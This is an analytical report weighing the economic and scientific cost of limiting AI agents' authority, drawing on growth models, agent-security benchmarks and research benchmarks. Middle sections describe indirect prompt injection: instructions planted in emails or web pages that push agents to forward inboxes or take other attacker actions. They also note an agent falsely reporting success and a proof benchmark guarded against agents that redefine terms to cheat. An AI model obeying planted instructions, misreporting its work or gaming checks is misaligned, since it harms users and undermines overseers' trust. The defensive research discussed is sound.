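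In Parisel's worked example, the blast-radius budget is 0.5. This lets an agent access anything within one top-level division but rules out access to nearly all pairs of resources in different divisions. One agent can write audit evidence on the operations side and read legal records on the corporate side. Its own permissions give it a blast radius of 0.875, which exceeds the budget. Another agent's own permissions, in the finance department, give it a radius of only 0.055. But it can also write to a queue read by an engineering agent that has access to a signing key. This raises the finance agent's effective radius to 0.219, which is four times as large but still within the budget.

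The budget is one of three conditions. Every significant channel of influence between agents must also be explicitly authorised, and no pair of agents may combine to defeat a separation that the company wants to keep. The example includes two agents that are each well inside the budget and would pass if reviewed separately, but one can influence the other and also controls the approval that releases a protected file to the other agent.

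Blast radius doesn't measure the value of an agent's work, so it can't show where the agent falls on the curve of benefit against harm. Someone has to set the budget by judging what the company can tolerate. The labels used to calculate blast radius cover the confidentiality and integrity of data, and Parisel leaves physical safety and financial loss to later work. An agent whose only permission is to delete the company's main database has a blast radius of zero, because the measure depends on the distance between actions and this agent has only one.

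## What growth models say about tools and agents

The delegation models concern one principal and one task, but much faster growth would have to come from AI systems working throughout an economy. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives the most direct estimate of how much growth a society would lose by keeping AI as a tool. It compares two extremes, a "Tool World" in which AI helps people but never replaces them, and an "Agent World" in which AI agents work at least as well as people and can multiply.

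### The equations for the two worlds

Output, Y, depends on physical capital K, technology A and labour. In Tool World, only the H human workers supply labour:

Y = K^α · (A·H)^(1−α)

In Agent World, N agents join them, each worth ω workers:

Y = K^α · [A·(H + ωN)]^(1−α)

Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so doubling the labour supply with the same capital raises output by about 57%. ω lies between 1 and 10. Adding ωN to H makes agents perfect substitutes for people, so no task needs a human once there are enough agents.

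Technology grows through research:

dA/dt = λ·R·A^φ

Here R is research effort, and λ is set so that productivity starts out growing at about 0.9% a year. With φ at 0.45, ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that a given research effort produces by about 30%. The two worlds differ in what counts as research effort:

- In Tool World, R = (1 + ψ) × human researchers, with ψ between 0.1 and 0.9.
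- In Agent World, R = human researchers + ψ′ × agent researchers, with ψ′ between 1 and 20.

The number of agents in the model depends on computing power. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. Each unit of hardware runs between 0.00001 and 0.01 agents. Starting between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents per unit also rises as computing gets cheaper, which represents agents helping to build more agents. By 2045, a dollar buys about 26 times as much computing as in 2025. It buys about 36 times as many agents at the weakest setting for this feedback and about 660 times as many at the strongest.

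### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times over the period 2025–2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's GDP in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's. Much of that average comes from a minority of extreme runs, in some of which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude richer. The median growth rates compound to a ratio of only about 1.65.

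Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and had little computing power. Agent World may have fallen behind because its formula for research leaves out the boost that tools give to human researchers, so a world with very few agents loses that boost and gains little from its agents.

Sytsma also sorted the runs by the share of researchers who were agents. Growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but by 2045 it was more than 30 percentage points a year faster where they made up 90% or more. He concludes that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits, which would make the trade-off sharp.

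This threshold arises partly because agents are expressed as a share of all researchers. If an agent does as much research as a person, and the number of human researchers stays the same, total effort is 1/(1 − share) times the human effort. A share of 10% gives 1.1 times, 50% gives 2 times, 90% gives 10 times and 99% gives 100 times. Going from 50% to 90% therefore requires nine times as many agents. The share was also a result of each run, not a policy that Sytsma varied. Runs reached 90% because computing was plentiful and agents were cheap, and both would have raised growth anyway. The finding therefore doesn't show what would happen if a government limited agents to half of all research posts.

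Several of the study's figures are inconsistent. The 2045 ratio appears as "three times", "nearly four times" and 3.55. The growth advantage above the 90% threshold is 15 points in the introduction, 25 in the summary and 30 in the results. The upper limit on an agent's research productivity is 10 researchers in the text but 20 in the table of inputs, and computing hardware loses 10% of its value a year in the text but 15% in the table. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the result, but they are a reason not to rely on its exact size.

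### How far the inputs fix the answer

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy limited by population size. The ranges he chose make the lead large. In a country with a million researchers, the best tools he allows would give the equivalent of 1.9 million researchers, however good AI becomes. A million of the best agents would give the equivalent of 21 million, and the country could keep adding agents.

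Tool World also leaves out most of what tools do, because its AI raises output only by helping researchers find ideas. In the model, an assistant that helps a call-centre worker answer more questions in an hour has no direct effect on output, although most studies of measured productivity concern tools of that kind.

Sytsma's assumptions about Agent World, by contrast, are favorable: agents replace workers perfectly, nobody resists the change, and researchers have already solved alignment. He acknowledges that growth would be significantly lower if people and agents needed each other, and that studies of present AI suggest they do. He also has no evidence for one of the model's most sensitive inputs, the change in φ as agents take over research. He lets φ rise or fall by up to 0.03, and a change of 0.01 shifts the gap in growth by one to three percentage points.

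The two worlds differ in capability as well as authority, which is the main difficulty in using them to judge how much authority matters. Sytsma describes Tool World as one in which AI is "never allowed (or never able)" to replace people fully. Elsewhere he identifies Tool World with narrow systems and Agent World with AGI. The gap of 3.8 percentage points therefore combines the effects of withholding permission and of lacking the technology. A society that kept AGI under narrow permissions would fit neither world.

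### Agents that do most of the work under approval

Simple arithmetic can supply the missing case. Suppose people used to do a whole job, and agents now do all of it except the approval steps, which take a share a of the original working time. If agents do the rest k times as fast, the job as a whole speeds up by

1 / (a + (1 − a)/k)

which can never exceed 1/a. This is the rule that Gwern applied to trading systems. The last column of the table puts the maximum speed-up into Sytsma's equation for ideas, with a constant number of human researchers and productivity growth that would start at 0.9% a year without AI.

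| Share of time for approvals | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | If they are 100 times as fast | Maximum | Technology after 20 years at the maximum (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 7.3 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 77 |

Sytsma's best tool, which multiplies a researcher's output by 1.9, belongs near the top row because it is equivalent to a process in which people still do more than half of the original work. Agents that need approval for 5% of that work could be up to ten times as productive as the tool. With capital fixed, a technology level of 7.3 would multiply output by about 3.6, compared with 1.2 for the best tool. This threefold difference is not far below the average gap between Sytsma's two worlds, even though the agents only do research and ask before every important step.

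This calculation is generous because it assumes that the full speed-up arrives on the first day and that experiments speed up as much as reasoning does. But Sytsma's treatment of agents is also generous, and under comparable assumptions a bounded system is much closer to Agent World than to Tool World.

The table also shows that an approval step gives up more of the possible speed-up when agents are faster. With agents ten times as fast as people, a 5% approval step keeps 69% of the possible speed-up. With agents 100 times as fast, it keeps 17%. So a rule that involves a marginal trade-off for one generation of models could involve a sharp one for a later generation.

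A country can relax the limit by training more reviewers. In many fields, one person can review a finished proposal while agents work on the next ten, so approvals limit how much work each reviewer can oversee, and more reviewers can oversee more work. Checking only one proposal in ten would also help, reducing a 5% burden to 0.5% and raising the maximum to 200, but the other nine would go ahead unreviewed. Neither remedy helps where the delay itself causes harm, as when a defence agent must block an attack within seconds.

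Limits on an agent's spending or on which systems it may access take no working time. But some of these limits rule out whole tasks, and the loss then depends on how well the permitted tasks can make up for the forbidden ones.

### Weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, and being extremely good at one does little to make up for being slow at another. Economists measure how well tasks can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, even infinite output on some tasks leaves total output finite, because the remaining tasks are weak links that limit the total. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3.

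They ask what would happen if AI did a group of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 1/2 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely is perhaps a third of GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that automating all of it would raise GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3, though their formula gives about 19%. This gain is very far from Sytsma's result, mainly because his agents can replace people in every task. It depends heavily on σ, since GDP would rise by 50% if σ is 1/2 and more than triple if σ is 3/4. The formula also holds output on the other tasks constant, so it leaves out anything that displaced workers would add by moving to them.

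The same formula applies to tasks that AI isn't permitted to do. If society reserves a share a of the economy for people and AI does everything else infinitely well, output is multiplied by (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 1/2 this is 1/a, the same limit as for approval steps. Reserving 5% allows a 20-fold gain at σ = 1/2, but only a 3.6-fold gain at σ = 0.3.

Limiting AI's authority reduces the possible gains only slightly while capability is the main bottleneck, but the loss grows as other bottlenecks disappear. Suppose AI can't do 40% of the work in an economy, and the law reserves another 5% for people. At σ = 1/2, the law reduces the greatest possible gain from 2.5 times to 2.2 times, a loss of 11%. If AI improves until it can do all but 1% of the work, the same law reduces the greatest possible gain from 100 times to about 17 times, a loss of 83%. At σ = 0.3, the losses are smaller, at 5% and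 54%, but follow the same pattern.

History gives some support for this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, or 57% with a lower value of σ. For agriculture alone, the loss would have been 28%. These percentages are rough because Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT, a step they themselves call heroic. Still, the estimates suggest that a list of permitted tasks that made sense when written could greatly reduce productivity growth if nobody revised it for decades.

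Jones and Tonetti project future growth with two versions of their model. In the first, automation continues at the pace of American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. A future in which machines eventually do everything is indistinguishable for 75 years from one in which about 3% of tasks always need a person. In the second version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour. A permanent human role would therefore barely reduce income for two generations in the slow version, but would reduce it enormously within 35 years in the fast one.

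These results are preliminary. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put the gain in 2060 at 19%. The fastest scenario has also changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses a version with growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

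### Low estimates, and where the value lies

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add far less to growth over the next decade than agents add in Sytsma's Agent World. If he is right, limiting AI's authority would reduce growth very little. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he put the share at 4.6% of tasks within a decade and the saving at about 14%, for a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the GDP gain at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

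This method suits small changes and can't represent an economy in which agents replace most workers. The result depends almost entirely on the 4.6% share, a 2024 judgement about what AI would be able to do. At the same saving per task, a share of 46% would make the gain ten times as large. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his figure. Typical forecasts are also fairly modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, and the median respondent in each expected annual growth of 2.5%.

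Others expect far more growth but disagree about which work will produce it. People who want to keep AI in an advisory role often point to science. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating research and development (R&D) would add less to growth than automating ordinary work. They estimate that R&D contributed about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly 20%, of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They accept that automating R&D alone could still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

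Sytsma's equations support the same conclusion, even though he emphasises research. In the runs where agents dominate research, technology roughly quadruples by 2045. With capital fixed, that multiplies output by about 2.5, while a hundredfold increase in the labour supply would multiply it by 20.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI can automate research by reasoning alone. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require just abstract reasoning, and that only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The rest involve handling samples, running equipment or managing long studies. An AI without permission to act could help with these tasks but not take them over.

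If they are right, systems that only advise would miss most of the economic value. But no single system would necessarily need broad authority. Ordinary work consists of millions of separate jobs, and an agent that processes invoices needs access to invoices but not to the payroll. Broad automation could therefore come from many agents with narrow permissions, as in the spread-out case. The drawbacks are that approvals would take human time in every job, and that agents which pass work to one another could together affect much more than any of them could alone.

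GDP also misses some of the benefits people care about most. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that better health from AI-based research could matter more for human well-being than faster growth. Several more decades of healthy life would be a transformative benefit even if output hardly changed, but it counts for little in Erdil and Barnett's comparison.

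### Growth against the risk of catastrophe

Sytsma calculates how valuable the safety of Tool World would have to be to make up for its slower growth, though he doesn't model catastrophes. He assumes a planner who discounts future output by 8% a year, and he varies how much the planner dislikes risk. In total over the period to 2045, Tool World would need extra benefits worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP for a planner who hardly minds risk, and 1.2 times for a very cautious one. These totals are small for an economy that ends up more than three times as rich because most of the gains come late, when a dollar of output counts for only about 21 cents, and because a cautious planner gives more weight to the runs in which agents achieve little. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

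Sytsma considers this a low bar. If a catastrophe cost the equivalent of 100 years of output, an added risk of 2.8 percentage points from agents would cancel a gain of 2.8 years' output, and an added risk of 1.2 points would cancel a gain of 1.2 years' output. Bounded agents would lower the bar further. If they captured three quarters of the gain, removing their limits would add only the last quarter, worth between 0.3 and 0.7 years of output. An added risk of 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points would cancel that, provided that the limits did prevent the catastrophe.

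Delay is also costly. In the median run, letting agents start to multiply a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. By that measure, delaying them for two years of extra safety work would cost as much as the most cautious planner would pay to stay in Tool World. Sytsma also cites Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that adopting a dangerous technology gradually can be the best policy because it gives people time to learn about the risks.

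In a 2024 paper that Sytsma summarises, Jones found that even explosive growth may not justify extreme risks, depending on people's attitude to risk, because each further increase in income adds less to a person's well-being. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth six times what a person spends in it. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, they should accept a risk of death of up to 17% for 3.55 times the income, and up to 43% for 100 times. If the benefit of extra income fades faster, at a standard coefficient of risk aversion of 2, the limits are 11% and 14%, and not even infinite income would justify a risk above one in seven. These illustrative figures assume a person who thinks only of themselves and gets the money at once. Anyone who also cares about later generations would accept much less risk.

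Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the large gains from AI, because people must first automate the vast majority of them, but may bring the risks forward, because breaking a single link can stop the whole chain. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, even infinite software would raise GDP by only about 2%. An agent with broad access to other people's software could therefore add little to output while putting much of it at risk.

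## Controlled tests of agents with restricted permissions

Growth models require an assumption about how much work a restricted agent can do. Some experiments measure this by giving similar agents the same tasks with different levels of authority. Their results differ mostly because the experiments used different tasks. In one experiment, the restricted agent did better than the one with more authority, and in another it completed nothing.

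### An agent that did worse with more freedom

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested a language model inside a business application that stores clients, tasks and invoices. They gave it 25 requests under two sets of rules. In the bounded version, the software hid any action the user had no right to take and checked each proposed action for missing or invalid details. If a name matched several records, it was meant to ask which one the user meant. It also held sensitive multi-step jobs until a person confirmed them. In the free version, they switched off the hiding, the checks and the wait for confirmation.

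| | Bounded | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed correctly | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Wrong changes to records | 0 | 2 |
| Requests that needed more from a person | 8 | 0 |
| Average time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

One request was to update John's phone number in a database with three Johns. The bounded version listed all three, and the user picked one. The free version chose the wrong John and reported success. Another request, to create a client, gave only a name. The bounded version got a list of the missing fields, asked the user for them and finished one exchange later. The free version got a general error message, guessed the details and needed three rounds.

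These examples suggest that authority was not the main difference between the two versions. Seven of the free version's eight failures came from requests with ambiguous names or several steps. More permissions would not have helped the agent work out which John the user meant, and the bounded version succeeded because it asked. The jobs with several steps failed every time the software skipped the confirmation, apparently because the program relied on that pause to run the steps in order. Those failures could be due to a fault in the altered program as much as to the agent's greater freedom. A fairer comparison would have kept the helpful error messages and the questions in the free version, and removed only the limits on what the agent could do. On routine requests, the two versions differed by one task in six.

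The freer version was also quite restricted. It had the same six possible actions, and the company's server still blocked anything the user wasn't authorised to do, which stopped three actions.

Sohail and Haider ran each request once under each set of rules. The free version failed both of the requests that the bounded version failed, and six others. If the limits made no difference, the chance that all six disagreements would favor the same version is 1 in 32. But five of the six come from the two kinds of request just described, so they are hardly independent. Zero wrong changes in 25 runs is also compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. Sohail and Haider argue that one run is enough where code enforces a limit whatever the model does. This is true of the hidden actions, but the only recorded harm came from ambiguous names, and the bounded version caught the ambiguity in only three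 of four cases.

The comparison with human workers is weaker still, because nobody did the tasks by hand. Sohail and Haider assumed a perfect score for people and took 81 seconds per action from industry figures, some of them from companies that sell this kind of software. Their claim that the bounded agent is 13.5 times as fast as a person depends on the 81-second figure.

The researchers also had a stake in the result, since they built the bounded system and present it as a package that other companies can install. They chose requests that would provoke the failures it was designed to prevent. During the evaluation they corrected a fault in its rules that had caused five rejections in a row, but they left the unrestricted version unable to finish jobs with several steps. They picked GPT-4o-mini as the model because it was cheap and not very capable. A stronger model might have asked about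 the three Johns without any prompting. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that limits can help a weak model do ordinary office work when refusals come with explanations, though they add about a second and a half to each action.

### Permissions fixed before the agent reads untrusted data

Most of the other experiments come from computer security. An agent that reads email or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker planted there, a technique called indirect prompt injection. Models can't reliably tell such instructions from ordinary data, so some defences limit what an agent can do after it has read them.

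*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that splits the agent into two models. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order. The second model reads the data but has no tools. If the user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes, the program fetches the notes, passes them to the second model and emails its summary to the colleague. An instruction hidden in the notes might spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the program doesn't contain one. The data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't create a new branch. CaMeL can also check where each piece of data came from, and refuse to send private information to someone with no right to see it.

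The user's request must therefore contain enough information to plan the whole job. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a request that doesn't. A user tells an agent to do whatever Alice's email asks, and the email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Nobody knows the agent will need Slack until it reads the email.

The Progent system starts with narrow permissions based on the request and revises them as the agent learns more. A language model proposes each revision, and a logic-checking program works out whether the new rules would allow anything the old ones forbade. If they would, the revision needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In the example, the agent gains permission to post on Slack after reading the email. Once it has looked up the user's name, it can post only to the user. A planted instruction to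 forward the inbox to a stranger would require a new permission, which the approver could refuse.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack. With GPT-4o as the model, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. With the initial permissions alone, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. In these tests the approver accepted every request, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each new permission, no attack succeeded.

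Progent's main setting let the agent freely use harmless tools that only read information, and mainly limited actions such as payments and messages. This may be one reason it lost so little legitimate work. In the same tests, a coarser filter that removed whole tools before the agent started, regardless of how the agent would use them, lost more legitimate work and stopped fewer attacks.

CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo varies greatly with the planning model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares its own system with earlier results in which CaMeL completed 74% of travel tasks with o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study's system, which also restricts the agent, completed 64% with Gemini, so restriction evidently did not make CaMeL's near-total failure inevitable. Different systems of hand-written rules seem to perform similarly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared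 Progent with a newer system on the same model, and both stopped every attack and completed similar shares of banking and office tasks.

The benefit of such limits also depends on how well a model resists planted instructions on its own. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on banking tasks, and none of the 20 attacks succeeded against either model, even with no defence. A strict list of permitted actions reduced the share of legitimate tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a genuine first payment to a new recipient. The list couldn't lower an attack success rate that was already zero, but it did block seven actions serving the attacker that the models attempted under attack, so there was some risk that the success rate didn't capture.

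Resistance to familiar attacks may not extend to new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, got past a filter protecting the recent model DeepSeek-v4-Pro in 8.2% of cases. The filter screens what the agent reads without changing its permissions, yet it reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Blocking the wrong content can evidently reduce task completion as much as restricting an agent's permissions.

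Several restricted agents can also be less secure together than each is alone, as one would expect from Parisel's account of reach. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee fails when one agent includes untrusted data in the instructions it passes to another. They restored the guarantee by making agents send instructions and data separately.

### Tasks that reveal what they need along the way

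AgentDojo hardly tests whether an agent can change its plan because of something it finds, which is the case that matters most to the wider dispute. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. The rest take three or four steps that a planner can work out from the request.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes. The tasks cover shopping, software management and daily life, and each has about seven steps. For example, a checkout page may ask the agent to log in first, and logging in may require a code from the user's email. The table averages their results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5.

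| Restriction | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 23% |
| Tools chosen at the start | 4% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL: whole plan fixed at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Progent: permissions revised during the task | 15% | 1.1% |
| DRIFT: initial plan, with checked departures | 33% | 1.7% |

CaMeL failed every task with every model because the planner had to write the program before anyone could know what it should do. Progent failed because it often assigned the wrong permissions when more than 30 tools were available, and the errors accumulated until it had blocked nearly everything useful. Even an agent that can gain permissions is hard to run well if nobody can tell which permissions it needs.

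*Agent-Sentry* (2026) confirms the result for CaMeL. On tasks drawn from both suites, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and scored 31% for useful work, almost all of it on AgentDojo tasks. It scored zero on the three kinds of task from AgentDyn.

These tests have their own biases. Three members of Li's team also helped to develop DRIFT, the restriction that performed best. Li's team deliberately chose tasks that defeat a fixed plan, whereas AgentDojo mostly contains tasks that suit one. Real work falls somewhere between the two. If an agent with a fixed plan could still do 90% of predictable tasks and none of the others, it could do about 84% of the tasks in AgentDojo's mix, but only 45% if half the tasks were predictable. Estimating how much work restrictions would prevent in a company, let alone an economy, requires knowing how much of that work is predictable.

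Broad authority is also most dangerous on open-ended tasks. On AutoDojo's banking tasks, attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 14% of the time when the user had specified everything and 67% when the user had left the choice of action to the agent. There were few tasks, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that is meant to take some of its instructions from what it reads has less basis for rejecting a planted one. Open-ended tasks may therefore have the greatest need for limits, even though they also lose the most from them.

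*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a branch in advance for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie pop-up or a browser that is already open. An average plan has about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the scored tasks without the restriction. The restricted version solved 28% of those in one attempt and 57% within five.

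The higher figure is achievable only if somebody can recognise which of the five attempts worked, and on a real computer the failed attempts might leave unwanted changes behind. The claim that the design improved a smaller model by 19% has the same problem, because it compares the best of three restricted attempts, at 29.0%, with what appears to be a single unrestricted attempt, at 24.4%. On one attempt the restricted version scores 22.0%, so the restriction lowered the small model's score only slightly. A separate planner helped the small model, though, and Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the planner's quality. The design processed about 1.9 times as much text as the unrestricted agent, and a variant that called the planner again at every step processed nearly 30 times as much.

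This kind of restriction should therefore reduce performance less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this trend across five models, with only a modest loss for the strongest. But a better planner helps only with situations that someone could foresee. In Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's score stayed at zero however good the model was, because the necessary information didn't exist when the planner wrote the program.

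All these tests also count every task equally, and none includes a task comparable to running a research programme or defending a national network. They therefore can't show whether AI's benefits are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. They show that an agent can do short, predictable jobs with narrow permissions and little loss in performance, but not whether the most valuable work consists of such jobs.

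### When a person's help raises success

A person can contribute knowledge, skill or permission, and experiments on human involvement often mix these together. *Magentic-UI* (2025) separates knowledge from skill. It describes an agent whose user can help plan the work and step in while the agent is doing it. The agent was tested on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a language model that had no tools playing the user. In one version the simulated user was more intelligent than the agent, and in the other it was equally intelligent but had extra information about the task. The study concludes that such help can raise the agent's accuracy towards that of people.

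As models improve, fewer users will probably be able to help an agent by being cleverer than it, but even a very capable agent can't know which John its user means unless it's told. The bounded business system benefited from this second kind of help when it asked its user questions. Its requests for confirmation didn't add such information, because a user who approves the creation of a client and an invoice tells the agent nothing new.

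A simple calculation shows when help does harm. Let an agent succeed with probability p when it works alone. A helper rescues a share c of its failures and spoils a share d of its successes, so the new success rate is

p + (1 − p)c − pd

If, to use invented rates, the helper rescues 40% of failures and spoils 5% of successes, an agent that succeeds half the time improves to 67.5%, while one that succeeds 95% of the time drops to about 92%. At these rates, help lowers the success rate of any agent that already succeeds more than about 89% of the time. Something similar happened with help from human players in advanced chess. An approval step might still be worth keeping above that point if the few failures it catches would be disastrous, because this calculation counts all failures equally.

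Simulated users don't get bored or have other demands on their attention, so they leave out much of what makes human oversight difficult. Studies with real people tend to be small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) observed twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, as they used Magentic-UI on three tasks that sometimes caused errors. Even if all twelve attempted every task, 36 attempts would leave a success rate uncertain by about 16 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also adjusted their standard of correctness when a participant changed the task. This is sensible, because part of the value of staying involved is being able to change the task, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of an agent working alone on a fixed task.

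Progent suggests saving a person's time by asking them only when the agent needs a new permission. On AgentDojo, 6% of the changes to its rules required approval. That figure is probably low because few of AgentDojo's tasks need anything unexpected, and an agent on open-ended work would have to ask much more often. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often, because they told their agents to finish every task without asking the user to confirm anything. Under those conditions, an agent using Progent completed 15% of open-ended tasks, compared with 55% for an agent with no limits. An agent that could ask a person for the permissions it lacked would presumably land somewhere between, but none of these experiments measured how much of the 40-point gap it would recover or how many interruptions that would take.

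## Research results obtained by systems with little authority

None of those tasks would have counted as a scientific advance, however well the agent did. Research is a better place to look for large benefits from bounded systems. Each case can be compared by what the system produced, what its operators let it do, who checked the result and how much work people still had to do.

### Predicting the shapes of proteins

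AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is the standard example of an advance by a system that only answers questions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Determining one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes the method. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

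AlphaFold had no authority. It couldn't order a chemical or start an experiment, and people decided which of its predictions to use and how. Its early predictions were easy to check because the answers already existed. In a 2020 contest, teams predicted protein shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment.

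Most of the 200 million predicted structures have no laboratory result to compare with, so users rely on the confidence score AlphaFold gives each part of a structure. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with experimental data and found errors even in some parts with high scores. The title of their paper, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, sums up their advice. A company that designs a drug around a predicted shape still has to make the drug and test it. AlphaFold produced a major scientific advance with no authority, but turning that advance into treatments takes further steps that it can't perform.

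### Solving open problems without a network connection

In mathematics, people can check a result easily even when nobody knows the answer in advance. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If the kernel accepts a proof, readers don't need to trust its author, whether that is a person or an AI system.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI agents on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent had to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

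The agents worked in a container with no network access. They could run commands, delegate to sub-agents and search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. Each had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A separate container checked the submission. It accepted a proof only if its statement was identical to the trusted one, it added no assumptions, and the kernel rechecked every step from the beginning and accepted it. Adamczewski and Bloom designed this for an agent that might cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the conjecture became trivially true.

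GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model then awaiting release, solved two of the 68. Four other leading models solved none under the same permissions, so the difference was in capability. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. In further attempts with larger budgets and other settings, Astra solved three more.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
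| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection of members has a different total. It states that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved it by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

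Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, initially charged Astra at an older model's prices by mistake, so the failed attempts actually cost between $545 and $572 each. When Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the scores, they removed only one solution, a $405 solution to conjecture 1. Nearly doubling the budget would therefore have raised the score from two to three. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, and none of those 172 attempts succeeded.

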